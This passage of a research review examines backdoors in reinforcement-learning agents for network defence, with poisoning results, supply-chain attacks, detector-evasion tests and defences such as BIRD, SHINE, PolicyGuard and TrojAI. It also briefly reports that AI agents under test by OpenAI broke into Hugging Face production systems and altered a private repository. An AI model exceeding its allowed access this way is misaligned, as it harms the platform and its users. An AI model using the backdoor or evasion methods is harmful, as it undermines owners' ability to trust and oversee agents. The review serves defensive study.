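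Success also drops fairly sharply if the attacker alters too few training steps. In a separate series of runs on Q*bert, each with 15 million training steps, success averaged 98.3 per cent at a poisoning rate of 0.03 per cent (about 4,500 altered steps) but only 21.1 per cent at 0.01 per cent (about 1,500).

In preliminary tests on Q*bert, the attack also worked against DQN, which stores and reuses old records. It succeeded 92.6 per cent of the time at a poisoning rate of 0.5 per cent and 88.5 per cent at 1 per cent. Both poisoning rates are much higher than PPO required on the same game. Records altered early in training can become less effective as the policy changes, so the attacker had to alter them when the training program drew them from storage.

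### The backdoor in CAGE Challenge 2

On CAGE Challenge 2, the target action was to do nothing. The defenders trained for five million steps, so a poisoning rate of 1 per cent means at most 50,000 altered steps. The table shows the results at each poisoning rate. The last column gives the defender's score when the trigger is absent, where zero is a perfect score.

| Poisoning rate | Q-Incept success | SleeperNets success | TrojDRL success | Clean return under Q-Incept |
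|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | n/a | n/a | −45.2 ± 15.7 |
| 0.5% | 30.1% ± 15.0 | 0% | 0% | −48.6 ± 16.7 |
| 1% | 93.2% ± 15.1 | 0.1% | 5.6% | −45.5 ± 8.0 |
| 1.5% | 100% ± 0 | 0.5% | 2.2% | −51.0 ± 7.4 |
| 2% | 98.6% ± 2.1 | 1.9% | 5.1% | −49.4 ± 7.5 |

Doubling the poisoning rate from 0.5 to 1 per cent roughly tripled Q-Incept's success rate, while the earlier attacks stayed below 6 per cent at every poisoning rate. When Rathbun and colleagues ran Q-Incept without falsifying the recorded actions, its success rate at 1 per cent poisoning fell from 93.2 to less than 5 per cent. This is good evidence that Q-Incept's higher success came from the false actions rather than from a better choice of steps to alter.

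Because no run can exceed 100 per cent, the average of 93.2 per cent and its standard deviation imply that the attack succeeded almost every time in four of the five runs and about 66 per cent of the time in the fifth. An attacker with a single chance to poison a defender would therefore probably succeed, but might end up with an unreliable trigger. At 1.5 per cent, the attack succeeded every time in all five runs.

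#### Did the backdoor affect ordinary defence?

At a poisoning rate of 1 per cent, the average clean return was 0.3 points below that of unpoisoned defenders. But each group had only five runs, and results varied so much between runs that the 95 per cent confidence interval for that gap extends about 19 points in either direction. Defenders poisoned with TrojDRL at 0.5 per cent averaged −39.3, better than the unpoisoned average, though there is no reason to think that poisoning improved them. The experiment shows no sign of a loss in ordinary performance, but it couldn't have detected a moderate one.

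The same variation helps the attacker. The scores of defenders trained without a backdoor had a standard deviation of 15.7 points between seeds, so a five-point gap between two defenders would give their owner no reason to suspect a backdoor. To detect a loss of that size, the owner would need to train many backdoor-free defenders for comparison, and the attacker could poison those too.

#### Why this network was harder to poison

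To reach a similar success rate, the attack needed a poisoning rate more than 30 times as high on CAGE Challenge 2 as on Q*bert. Rathbun and colleagues' measurements suggest a possible reason. On most tasks, Q-Incept changed the recorded action in about half of the steps it altered. On CAGE Challenge 2, the share rose from about half to 87 per cent by the end of training. They take this to mean that the difference in value between good and bad actions was much larger than in the other tasks, and that the defender became very likely to choose the good ones.

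Both could also make a defender harder to poison. If doing nothing loses a lot of reward, a false reward within the normal range may not make up for the loss. And if a well-trained defender seldom does nothing, an attack such as SleeperNets, which leaves the actions alone, has few chances to reward inaction. Q-Incept can instead relabel a good action as doing nothing. However, Rathbun and colleagues use the gap in value only to explain the changed actions, and they didn't vary it on its own, so its link to the higher poisoning rate is a guess.

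### What the experiment leaves open

The most important limitation for network defence is the trigger. In the Atari games, it was a checkerboard pattern added to the screen. Rathbun and colleagues found no obvious equivalent for CAGE Challenge 2, so they added an extra input to the defender's observation, which is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. This ensures the trigger can't appear by accident and makes it easier to compare the attacks fairly. But an intruder couldn't change that input by scanning or breaking into a machine. Somebody would have to alter the data on its way to the defender, and an owner who inspected the inputs might ask what the extra one was for.

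A trigger made of ordinary alerts would be easier for an intruder to produce. It would also break the assumption behind the proofs, because legitimate activity could sometimes set it off. The defender would then fail to act when it should during ordinary tests, which would lower its clean return and might expose the backdoor. The results for the extra input don't show how well an attacker could manage that trade-off.

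The experiment also tested only one target action on this network, doing nothing, which needs no target machine. It did not test whether an attacker could as easily make the defender restore one particular server. The success rate does not measure damage either. A single step of inaction may make little difference, but if the trigger stayed on throughout an episode, B-line could disrupt the factory's server for most of it.

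Finally, the attacker needs access to the training records after each episode and before the policy update. According to *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026), this often means installing malware with memory access on the training machine. An intruder who can do that can probably do much other harm, but a backdoor has the advantage of staying in the policy after the malware is gone. Later attacks need less access. The one in *Beware Untrusted Simulators* works through a tampered simulator, without seeing or changing any rewards, and the one in *Fox in the Henhouse* works through policies from a third party.

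## Where in the supply chain can a backdoor enter?

An agent's supply chain consists of everything that goes into it and everyone who handles it. An attacker who can't reach the agent's training records may still be able to tamper with the software that trains it, the finished weights or the machine that runs it. The point where a backdoor enters determines how much access the attacker needs and which checks could reveal the tampering.

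### From borrowed code to a running agent

A company that wants a defender agent will probably start with public training code or a policy somebody else has trained, such as KEEP or H-MARL Expert. The code relies on libraries (packages of ready-made functions) for the neural network, the PPO algorithm and the simulator. The company's developers train the agent, perhaps on rented computers, save its weights in a file and copy the file to the machine that will run it.

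In *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2025) trace backdoors through the stages listed in the table. They adapted these stages from SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework for protecting ordinary software. The table also gives a check that could reveal tampering at each stage.

| Stage | Who has access | What tampering can achieve | What could reveal it |
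|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed code and pretrained weights | the original developers, the hosting site, anyone with their passwords | a backdoor in the agent from the start | comparing the files with a copy from the original developers |
| Libraries and simulator | the maintainers, anyone who can pass off a package as theirs | a backdoor in every agent that developers train with them | comparing the code with an earlier version and reading the differences |
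| Training | the developers, the owner of any rented computers, malware | false observations, actions or rewards in the training records | comparing the records with a separate log from the simulator |
| Packaging and delivery | whoever stores, copies or re-uploads the finished agent | different weights from those the developers tested | comparing the weights with a fingerprint that the developers took after training |
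| Machine that runs the agent | its operators, other programs on it | different weights in memory, although the file is intact | checking the weights in memory |

Most of these checks compare something with a trusted original, so they can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the original. According to Vyas and colleagues, developers also rarely modify borrowed components, because small changes can make training much less effective. A malicious component can therefore stay in use for a long time.

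### A library that infects every agent

TrojanentRL, one of two attacks in the same paper, hides the backdoor in the library code that manages the experience store, where the training program keeps its records. The tampered code alters a small share of these records while the agent trains. In the version in Vyas's thesis, it altered 0.03 per cent of 20 million steps, or about 6,000. The attacker doesn't need to break into the developers' computers, because the developers install the library themselves.

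Vyas and colleagues present this as an attack that needs much less access than earlier ones. This is true of how the attacker gets in, but once the library is running, it has the same control over the training records as malware on the training machine would. A tampered library could therefore probably deliver other training attacks, including Q-Incept, the one that worked on CAGE Challenge 2.

Developers who distrust an agent might retrain it, but if they use the same library, the new agent will get the backdoor too, even if they change its neural network design. Vyas and colleagues argue this without testing it, but the reasoning is sound as long as the trigger can still appear in the new agent's observations. Retraining from scratch with a clean library would avoid the problem, but the developers would first have to suspect the library. Vyas and colleagues cite a user study in which people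 rarely noticed backdoors in such secondary parts of the code.

### Altered weights and memory faults

The second attack, InfrectroRL, changes the weights of a finished agent. It needs no training data and takes minutes on a graphics processor, whereas attacks during training can take hours or days. But the attacker needs a copy of the weights and a way to get the altered version to the victim. For a public model, the attacker could download the original, alter it and upload the result under a similar name, perhaps as an improved version. An insider could also swap the file before delivery.

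Vyas argues that start-ups are especially exposed to backdoors because they can't afford to train good agents themselves. This argument is stronger for robots and vehicles than for a small network defender, which a developer can train cheaply in a fast simulator such as MiniCAGE.

InfRLhammer, a third attack in the thesis, leaves the weights file unchanged. It relies on Rowhammer, a weakness in memory chips that lets a program change bits in one row of memory cells by repeatedly reading a neighbouring row. Such faults can make a running agent use different weights from those in its file. Vyas simulated the faults rather than causing them in real chips.

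The thesis describes InfRLhammer as needing very few privileges, because the attacker needs no access to the training process. But the attacker must know all the agent's weights, have a small sample of ordinary observations and run a program on the same machine. Running that program could be the hardest condition to meet on a well-protected server that runs only the defender.

### Results on Atari games

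Vyas and colleagues tested the attacks on Atari games, with 150 episodes per game. Each cell in the table gives the attack success rate, then the drop in score when the trigger is present, as a percentage of the score without the trigger.

| Game | TrojanentRL | InfrectroRL, 2025 paper | InfrectroRL, thesis | InfRLhammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 97 / 100 | 99 / 100 | 98 / 100 | 69 / 93 |
| Breakout | 30 / 41 | 100 / 99 | 40 / 99 | 42 / 98 |
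| Q*bert | 31 / 71 | 100 / 100 | 35 / 46 | 65 / 77 |
| Space Invaders | 23 / 78 | 100 / 73 | 62 / 59 | 77 / 91 |
| Seaquest | 97 / 99 | 100 / 98 | n/a | n/a |
| Beam Rider | 100 / 92 | 100 / 76 | n/a | n/a |

TrojanentRL's success rate on Breakout is close to the 25 per cent that an agent choosing at random among the game's four actions would achieve. Even so, the trigger reduced the agent's score by 41 per cent. Vyas considers the loss of score a better measure of danger than the success rate, because one wrong action at the wrong moment can be catastrophic. An agent that keeps repeating the same action is also easier to catch in a later investigation.

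Without the trigger, agents backdoored with TrojanentRL earned 76 to 100 per cent of a clean agent's score, depending on the game. The range was 84 to 100 per cent for InfrectroRL across both accounts and 79 to 99 per cent for InfRLhammer. An owner might become suspicious of an agent that scored a fifth or more below a clean one.

These figures call for caution because the paper and the thesis disagree about both InfrectroRL and TrojDRL, the older attack that serves as the baseline. The largest disagreement about InfrectroRL is on Q*bert, where its success rate is 100 per cent in one and 35 per cent in the other. The loss of score that TrojDRL causes on Breakout, Q*bert and Space Invaders is exactly 50, 70 and 40 percentage points higher in the paper than in the thesis, which looks more like a copying error than a difference between experiments. The discrepancy changes which attack does more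 damage on Breakout, where TrojanentRL lowers the score by 41 per cent and TrojDRL lowers it by 53 per cent in the paper but 3 per cent in the thesis.

The baseline also had an unusually low success rate on Breakout, 27 per cent in both accounts, whereas Rathbun and colleagues had measured 99.8 per cent for a version of the same attack on that game. Matching this baseline is therefore weak evidence that a new attack is as good as the older ones.

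InfrectroRL's clean scores in the thesis might also be higher than the altered weights file would achieve on its own, because Vyas disabled the altered weights in those tests. Without this step, the attack had worked less well on some games, such as Breakout. But an attacker who supplies only a weights file can't disable part of it whenever the trigger is absent.

Vyas tested none of the three attacks on a network defender, but expects them to transfer with minor changes, using a rare combination of network events as the trigger instead of a patch of pixels. That may be right for TrojanentRL, since Q-Incept has already used false training records to plant a backdoor in a CAGE defender. There is no comparable evidence for the other two.

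### Agents that learn from recorded data

Trajectory optimisation models, a family of agents trained by offline reinforcement learning, learn to reproduce the recorded actions that led to a given return. In *TrojanTO*, Dai, Ma and colleagues (2025) found that false rewards had almost no effect on these models, because they aren't trained to maximise reward.

The Baffle attack poisons the recorded data before training, and it needed to alter 10 per cent of that data. A later attack, TrojanTO, instead modifies the finished model. It used about 0.3 per cent as many recorded episodes as the original training set contains, and succeeded about twice as often as Baffle.

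Dai and colleagues tested TrojanTO on six simulated robot tasks with three types of model. The trigger appeared at one step in each episode, and the attack counted as a success if every part of the robot's action came close enough to the target. The attack succeeded 72 per cent of the time on average, and the altered models kept 91 per cent of their clean return.

The results behind the averages vary widely. With one type of model, the attack always succeeded on a running task but only 30 per cent of the time when a four-legged robot had to find its way through a maze. On a kitchen task, the same type of model kept less than half of its clean return, a drop that an owner would surely notice.

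The attack's success also depended heavily on the target action. In a preliminary experiment, it worked almost every time when the target was to push every joint as hard as possible in one direction, but only 11 per cent of the time on a walking task when the target was in the middle of the range. A CAGE defender chooses from a list of separate actions, so an attacker wouldn't face this particular difficulty.

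TrojanTO can also make an agent keep taking the target action after the trigger has gone. It still worked well when tests required the action for 15 more steps. A similar effect in a network defender would be more dangerous than a single step of inaction, but the intruder would still have to get the trigger into the defender's observations.

### Has anything like this happened?

Attackers have compromised libraries that machine-learning developers use. In December 2022, someone uploaded a malicious package called torchtriton to Python's public package index. It had the same name as an internal component of PyTorch, the neural network library. Because the installer gave priority to the public index, people who installed PyTorch's nightly test versions got the malicious package. Vyas recounts that it copied login keys and other personal files and sent them to an outside server. The uploader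 later described this as security research.

The xz backdoor took much longer to prepare. A contributor to XZ Utils, a widely used compression library, gradually earned its developers' trust and became a maintainer. Versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 then contained hidden code that could let an attacker bypass the login check on some Linux systems and run commands. The backdoor was discovered in March 2024, before those versions had reached many working systems.

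Both incidents show that attackers can get malicious code into software that developers trust, but neither changed a trained model. The PyTorch package stole files, and the xz backdoor opened a way into computers. Thieves can sell stolen login keys straight away, but a backdoor in an agent is useful only to someone who knows where the agent will run and can produce the trigger there, so it is a more plausible choice for a patient intruder with a particular target than for an ordinary criminal.

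#### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into part of the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. An intruder with enough access to such a platform could replace a model's weights, and everyone who downloaded the model afterwards would get the altered version.

There is no evidence that this happened. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports no sign of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications that run on the site). The company also checked its published packages and the software images it distributes, and found them clean. OpenAI reports that its agents changed one private source-code repository at Hugging Face, but that the change never reached a release or a working system.

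The statement about models covers only public ones, and Hugging Face was still assessing whether the intrusion had affected partners' or customers' data. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* notes that the finding rested on the company's own investigation and had not been independently confirmed at the time. The incident therefore shows that intruders can get deep into a platform that distributes models, but it does not show that they have used one to spread a backdoor.

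#### Backdoors in agents already in use

None of these incidents involved a backdoor in a deployed reinforcement learning agent. Vyas and colleagues distinguish the well-documented general weaknesses from backdoors in deep RL components, which they describe as unexplored. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that deployed agents are free of backdoors, because an owner might never discover one. Attackers may also have had few targets in network defence so far, since Rice and colleagues know of no working network that relies on such an agent.

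### Signatures, provenance and inventories

A developer can sign a model so that users can detect later changes. The signing program computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file does, and then combines it with a private key that only the developer holds. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this file.

A signature would expose a copy of a model altered with InfrectroRL on a public site if users check it against the original developer's key. If they accept whatever key comes with the download, the attacker can sign the altered file. A signature also doesn't show that the signer is honest or that the original model was clean. Requiring a signature from the PyTorch developers would have blocked the fake package, but a signature would not have been enough against the xz backdoor, because a maintainer of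 the project planted it.

A provenance record documents how a file was made. Under SLSA, it identifies the source code and the system that built the software from it. At SLSA's higher levels, the build system signs the record and isolates jobs from one another, so a developer can't easily forge one. For a trained agent, a useful record would also include the versions of the libraries and simulator, the training settings, the random seed and the hash of the final weights.

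Such a record can prove that a particular training run produced a particular set of weights. If somebody alters the weights afterwards, their hash will no longer match the one in the record. But if the training run used a tampered library, the record will be accurate even though the agent has a backdoor. Once somebody discovers the tampering, developers can use their records to find every agent they trained with that library.

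A component inventory, often called a software bill of materials, also helps to find backdoors that are already known. It lists every library in a product, including the libraries that other libraries depend on. Once the xz backdoor was discovered, an organisation with a good inventory could quickly check for versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1. Before then, the inventory would have listed those versions without any warning. For an agent, the inventory should also include borrowed weights, which can carry a backdoor as easily as code can.

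### Isolated and repeated training

Isolated training takes place on a machine without an internet connection, using only approved software. This makes it hard for an intruder to reach the training records and stops malware such as the fake PyTorch package from sending out what it steals. TrojanentRL would still work, because the tampered library contains everything it needs, so developers also have to inspect what they bring in.

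Retraining an agent can test whether its weights came from the stated process. A second team trains the agent again on its own machines, using the same code, simulator, settings and random seed, and compares the results. If the weights are identical, nobody changed them after the first run, and malware on only one team's machines didn't affect them. But if both teams used the same tampered library, the weights may match and still contain a backdoor.

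Getting identical weights is also difficult. Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give slightly different results, and graphics processors don't always add in the same order. These differences can grow during training, much as they do between random seeds. A mismatch therefore doesn't prove tampering unless the developers have first made training fully repeatable.

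The second team could guard against a bad library by using a separately written one. The two agents would then have different weights even if neither had a backdoor, so the teams could compare only their behaviour. That comparison would miss a backdoor unless the tests happened to include the trigger. Deploying the agent built with the more trustworthy software would make more sense than relying on the comparison to find a problem.

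None of these measures protects an agent from memory faults, because the signed file stays intact. The operator can use error-correcting memory, which Vyas recommends for defenders of critical infrastructure, although the thesis also cites research that has found ways around it. The operator can also recompute the hash of the weights in memory while the agent runs. Vyas considers continuous monitoring impractical for large or real-time systems, but a small policy network like a CAGE defender's takes only a fraction of a second to hash, so its operator could check it before every decision. The check would then miss only faults that occurred between it and the decision.

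## Can a backdoor be found or removed?

Signatures and provenance records can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the agent when it was signed, so an owner who distrusts the source has to examine the agent itself. This is difficult because ordinary tests rarely contain the trigger. Testers also usually have no list of correct actions to compare the agent's actions with, so a planted action can look like a poor decision.

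Researchers have proposed defences that clean the observations, repair the policy or monitor the agent while it runs. In games, several work well against the attacks they were designed to stop. None of the tests described below involved a network defender.

### Cleaning the observations

In 2022, Bharti and colleagues proposed removing the trigger from each observation before the policy receives it. As Vyas describes it, the method has three steps:

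1. Run the agent where no trigger can appear, and record its observations.
2. Calculate the directions in which these observations vary most. Together they form the "safe subspace".
3. From then on, replace each new observation with the nearest point in the safe subspace, and give that to the policy.

Suppose an agent observes only two numbers, the requests a server receives and the replies it sends, and the two are always equal in clean operation. Every clean observation then lies on the line through (10, 10) and (20, 20). If each number has variance v, all four entries of the covariance matrix are v. Its eigenvectors are (1, 1), with eigenvalue 2v, and (1, −1), with eigenvalue 0. The defence keeps the first direction and discards the second, so it replaces each number with the average of the two.

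A trigger that adds 5 requests and removes 5 replies turns (20, 20) into (25, 15). The defence replaces both counts with their average, 20, so the policy receives (20, 20) and the trigger is gone. But if the trigger is a burst of 70 requests and 70 replies, the observation (70, 70) is already on the line where the two counts are equal, so the defence doesn't change it.

The second trigger is in-distribution, meaning it looks like an observation the environment could produce by itself. Ashcraft and Karra introduced such triggers to deep RL in 2021. Bharti and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover them, because it applies only when the trigger lies entirely in the discarded directions.

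Vyas tested the defence on the Atari game Breakout with two triggers. The first was a white square, 3 pixels by 3, in the corner of the screen. With about 21,000 clean observations, the defence brought the agent's score back to its level without the trigger. The defence failed against the second trigger, a missing tile in the wall of bricks. Even with more than 36,000 observations, the agent's score stayed about as low as with no defence. Keeping more or fewer directions made little difference.

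The missing tile is an imperfect example of an in-distribution trigger. Vyas concedes that the game's rules could hardly produce it, so a check based on those rules might have caught it. The defence also took several days to run, longer than it took to train the agent.

On CAGE Challenge 2, the method would probably stop the backdoor that Rathbun and colleagues planted. Their trigger was an extra input that is always 0 in clean operation, so the projection would set it back to 0. An owner could get the same result by deleting the input. A trigger made of ordinary alerts would be much more likely to survive the projection.

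### Reconstructing the trigger

BIRD, which Chen and colleagues published in 2023, tries to work out what the trigger looks like. It relies on the critic, the part of the agent that predicts the return. In many attacks, false rewards teach the critic to expect a high return when the trigger is present. BIRD therefore searches for a small change δ to the observations that raises the critic's predictions. In simplified form, it maximises

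average of V(o + δ) − penalty for the size of δ

where V is the critic's prediction and o an ordinary observation. BIRD then adds the best δ to the agent's observations in a clean environment. If the real return falls sharply although the critic predicts a high one, BIRD concludes that the agent has a backdoor.

To remove the backdoor, BIRD finds the neurons that respond most strongly to δ and resets their weights. It then trains the agent further with δ sometimes present, so the agent learns to act normally when δ appears. A penalty on changes to the policy's action probabilities helps preserve what the agent already does well.

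A fall in return doesn't prove that someone planted a backdoor, since small changes to an observation can also fool an honestly trained agent. The owner would presumably want to fix either problem. A more serious weakness is the reliance on unusually high predictions. *BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) points out that rewards can look normal while a backdoor is active, as they do under Q-Incept. In the earlier one-decision example of Q-Incept, the trigger raised the best available return only from 99 to 100, which would be hard to distinguish from the critic's ordinary errors.

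SHINE, published by Yuan and colleagues in 2024, starts from episodes in which the agent may have met the trigger. It identifies the steps that contributed most to a failure, then the parts of the observation that mattered most at those steps, and uses these parts as its estimate of the trigger. SHINE then retrains the agent to do well when the trigger is present, while limiting any drop in its ordinary performance.

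SHINE doesn't depend on the critic predicting a high return, but it needs examples of failures. Before using it, the owner of a network defender might have to suffer an intrusion and recognise that the defender's behaviour contributed to it.

### Altered weights and tampered libraries

Vyas and colleagues tested the defences BIRD and SHINE on agents with an older backdoor, TrojDRL, and on agents whose weights they had altered with InfrectroRL after training. Vyas later tested InfRLhammer, which simulates memory faults. The table gives average scores with the trigger present after each defence had run. Scores in Pong range from −21 to 21.

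| Defence | Backdoor | Pong | Breakout | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD | TrojDRL | 20.0 | 275 | 548 |
| BIRD | InfrectroRL | −19.9 | 17 | 264 |
| BIRD | InfRLhammer | −19.3 | 19 | 263 |
| SHINE | TrojDRL | 20.9 | 330 | 545 |
| SHINE | InfrectroRL | −20.4 | 5 | 190 |
| SHINE | InfRLhammer | −20.7 | 35 | 142 |

Both defences restored good play after TrojDRL, but after the other two attacks the agents still lost almost every point in Pong. The exact figures are less reliable than this pattern. For example, the thesis gives 214 instead of 264 for InfrectroRL under BIRD, and its text and tables disagree about several other scores.

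BIRD may have failed because it searches for a signal that InfrectroRL doesn't create. InfrectroRL changes the weights directly, without any false rewards, so the critic never learns to predict a high return when the trigger appears. SHINE's failure is harder to explain, because SHINE looks for the causes of failed episodes regardless of how the backdoor was inserted. The trigger, at 2 pixels by 2, may have been too small for it. Vyas notes that many defences had not been evaluated on triggers smaller than 3 by 3.

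BIRD and SHINE both end with more training, so neither can help against TrojanentRL while the owner keeps using the tampered library, which would add false records during that training too. If the owner switched to a clean copy of the library, the backdoor would be an ordinary training-time one, which BIRD and SHINE can sometimes remove.

### Monitoring the agent's neurons

A trigger that looks ordinary on the screen may still produce unusual activity inside the agent's neural network. Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis used this idea in 2024 for a detector called Neural Watchdog, which Vyas describes in the thesis. They tested it in MiniGrid, a simple grid world, where an agent had to reach a goal without walking into lava. The trigger was a cross of lava squares, which the game could produce by chance but rarely did. During training, the agent received a reward for walking into the lava whenever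 the cross appeared. Without the trigger, it reached the goal about 95 per cent of the time, as did an agent trained without the backdoor.

The detector records the activations of the agent's neurons over 10,000 clean episodes and works out a normal range for each of 64 neurons, for example from the 2nd to the 98th percentile. It then counts how many neurons leave their range during a new episode and raises an alarm if the count passes a threshold. At the best setting, it caught 92 per cent of episodes with the trigger and gave a false alarm in 3 per cent of clean ones.

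The area under the curve (AUC) summarises the detector's performance over all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen episode with the trigger gets a higher count than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Nine versions of the detector scored between 0.96 and 0.98.

These are good results for such a simple method, but they come from one environment and one kind of trigger. Vyas also suggests concentrating on the neurons that react most strongly to the trigger, but an owner who has never seen the trigger couldn't identify those neurons.

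When triggers are rare, even a low false alarm rate can mean that most alarms are false. If the trigger appears in one of 10,000 episodes, the detector would raise about 300 false alarms and probably one real one. In network defence, a genuine intrusion might also push neurons outside their normal range, especially if the clean episodes contained few attacks. The detector would then raise false alarms during an attack, when the owner most needs the defender to keep working.

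### Judging each step from outside

An owner can't monitor neurons if the supplier keeps the weights secret. *PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) therefore uses only the agent's observations and actions. Its detector learns normal behaviour from 20,000 clean episodes, then gives each new step an uncertainty score without waiting for the episode to end.

The score comes from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that becomes less certain as it moves away from examples it has seen. With one example, no noise and a standard choice of settings, its uncertainty at distance d from the example is

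1 − exp(−d²)

The uncertainty is 0 at the example, 0.63 at distance 1 and 0.98 at distance 2. PolicyGuard measures distance between summaries of behaviour, which a neural network produces from an episode's whole sequence of observations and actions. Since the rest of the current episode hasn't happened yet, PolicyGuard fills it in with endings from recorded episodes. It calculates the uncertainty with many different endings and averages the middle half of the results.

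Guo and Huang tested PolicyGuard on three Atari games with pixel triggers and four two-player contests in which the opponent's movements are the trigger. They also tested it on "hard-coded" backdoors, in which an ordinary if-statement switches to a second, harmful policy. The table gives the average AUC for single steps. STRIP comes from image classification, and PolicyCleanse looks for triggers in an opponent's behaviour.

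| Detector | Pixel trigger, learned | Opponent trigger, learned | Pixel trigger, hard-coded | Opponent trigger, hard-coded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 0.900 | n/a | 0.482 | n/a |
| PolicyCleanse | n/a | 0.718 | n/a | 0.503 |
| SHINE | 0.819 | 0.796 | 0.826 | 0.810 |
| PolicyGuard | 0.856 | 0.859 | 0.868 | 0.878 |

STRIP did better than PolicyGuard on learned pixel triggers, but it needs the policy's action probabilities and was no better than guessing on hard-coded backdoors. SHINE came fairly close to PolicyGuard throughout, but it works only after the episode has ended.

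PolicyGuard also detected Q-Incept, the attack that worked on CAGE Challenge 2, though only in tests on Atari games. On Pong, it caught 75 per cent of the affected steps and gave false alarms on 10 per cent of the others. At that rate, a 100-step CAGE episode with no attack would produce about ten false alarms. PolicyGuard doesn't choose a safe action after an alarm, and a network defender has no obvious one to fall back on.

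An attacker who knows about a detector can try to evade it. Guo and Huang simulated this in two of the contests by choosing harmful actions that the detector classified as normal. With up to 40 per cent of the training data poisoned, the agent didn't learn the backdoor. Above that, the backdoor began to work, but the agent won fewer ordinary games and its uncertainty scores rose. These results are encouraging, but they cover only one evasion strategy.

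Guo and Huang also prove that steps with the trigger receive higher scores on average. But the proof assumes that those steps lie further from the clean examples than ordinary steps do, which the designer of an in-distribution trigger tries to prevent. An unusual action might still reveal the trigger, for instance if the agent ignores an alert it would normally act on.

#### Replacing suspicious actions

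Yu and colleagues' own defence, BehaviorGuard, does step in. It compares the probability of each action with its average in clean runs:

drift = ½ Σ ((p − μ) / σ)²

Here p is the current probability of an action, μ and σ are that probability's average and standard deviation, and the sum covers all actions. Suppose an agent has three actions, with averages of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and standard deviations of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.05. On an ordinary step with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the drift is 1. If a trigger changes the probabilities to 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the drift rises to 116.5.

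If the drift stays high for several steps in a row, BehaviorGuard replaces the agent's actions with the most common action at the same point in clean runs. Yu and colleagues report that it outperforms earlier defences for both single agents and groups, without retraining.

The method looks poorly suited to network defence. A good defender seldom restores the operational server, so the average probability of that action is close to zero. When the defender rightly restores it, the drift will be very large. The replacement is also a problem, because the right action at step 40 depends on what the intruder is doing, not on what the defender usually does then.

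BehaviorGuard also needs reliable averages. Yu and colleagues found that backdoors distort an agent's action probabilities even when the trigger is absent, so averages from the suspect agent may be distorted. Averages from another agent may not fit the suspect agent, because even agents trained without backdoors often behave differently from one another.

### Searching for an opponent's trigger

*Plan2Cleanse* (2026) treats the search for a trigger as a planning problem. It simulates many sequences of opponent moves and looks for one that gives the agent a low return. Once it finds one, it plans the agent's actions to avoid the harm.

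This search suits network defence better than looking for patches of pixels, because an intruder would naturally use scans and break-ins as the trigger. A developer could run it in the CAGE simulator. However, any sequence that leads to a low return counts as a trigger, so the search can't distinguish a planted backdoor from an ordinary weakness, such as those that Meijer's trained attacker exploited. That distinction matters to an owner deciding whether to trust the supplier, though it may not matter much to one who only wants a reliable defender.

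A search can also miss the trigger. In CAGE Challenge 2, even if an attacker had only ten actions to choose from at each step, there would be ten billion sequences of ten steps. Planning methods concentrate on promising sequences, but a well-designed backdoor produces no warning signs until the trigger is nearly complete.

### Access and cost

The defences need very different kinds of access:

| Defence | What the owner needs | Work before use | Work at each step |
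|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | clean observations | several days in Vyas's test | one projection |
| BIRD | weights, critic, clean environment | search for the trigger, then further training | none |
| SHINE | weights, episodes that may contain the trigger | analysis of failures, then retraining | none |
| Neural Watchdog | neuron activity, clean environment | 10,000 clean episodes | count of unusual neurons |
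| PolicyGuard | observations and actions, clean environment | 20,000 clean episodes and training a second model | second model, run with many possible endings |
| BehaviorGuard | action probabilities, trusted clean runs | averages from those runs | one short sum |
| *Plan2Cleanse* | simulator with an opponent | search through the opponent's moves | planning |

The owner of a small CAGE defender could meet most of these requirements, because the CAGE simulator is public and fast. A clean environment is harder to obtain on a company's real network, because nobody can be sure it has no intruder.

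Vyas says network defenders hadn't been tested because the field had no established benchmark for backdoors. But Rathbun and colleagues had already planted backdoors in CAGE defenders, and those agents would be a reasonable place to start. Vyas also argues that game scores wouldn't be enough for network defenders, and suggests measuring how often the defender contains a threat and how quickly the detector responds.

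### What TrojAI found

The largest public effort to find backdoors in AI models was TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. It began in 2020 with detecting backdoors and expanded in 2022 to include removing them. Teams submitted detectors, and the programme tested them on models without revealing which ones had backdoors. One set of models contained more than 300 deep RL agents trained in a MiniGrid lava world, with in-distribution triggers.

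*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, identifies two main ways to detect a backdoor in a finished model. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast, and works best on small models when there are clean and backdoored examples to compare. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model to a likely trigger, as BIRD does. It needs much more computing power but was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially as models grew larger.

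Neither approach transferred easily. A detector that worked on images often failed on language, and adapting it took considerable work. The teams also found "natural trojans", weaknesses that a model develops without tampering, for example by associating cows with grass. Attackers can exploit these too, so finding a trigger doesn't prove that somebody planted it.

Reese and colleagues describe complete removal as an unsolved problem. The programme's methods could reduce the threat, but the owner couldn't be certain that no backdoor remained. The researchers recommend combining safeguards, including checks on where data and models come from, filtering at run time and continuous monitoring.

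Weight analysis deserves more attention for network defenders. Vyas objects that the TrojAI approach requires training a large number of agents, which is impractical for something like a self-driving car. But a CAGE defender is a small network that can be trained with little compute in MiniCAGE, so a developer could train hundreds of clean and backdoored defenders and use them to train a detector. InfrectroRL might be easy to detect this way, because it creates a first-layer neuron that responds only to the trigger, followed by unusually strong connections. A detector trained on known attacks could still miss a new one.

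### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

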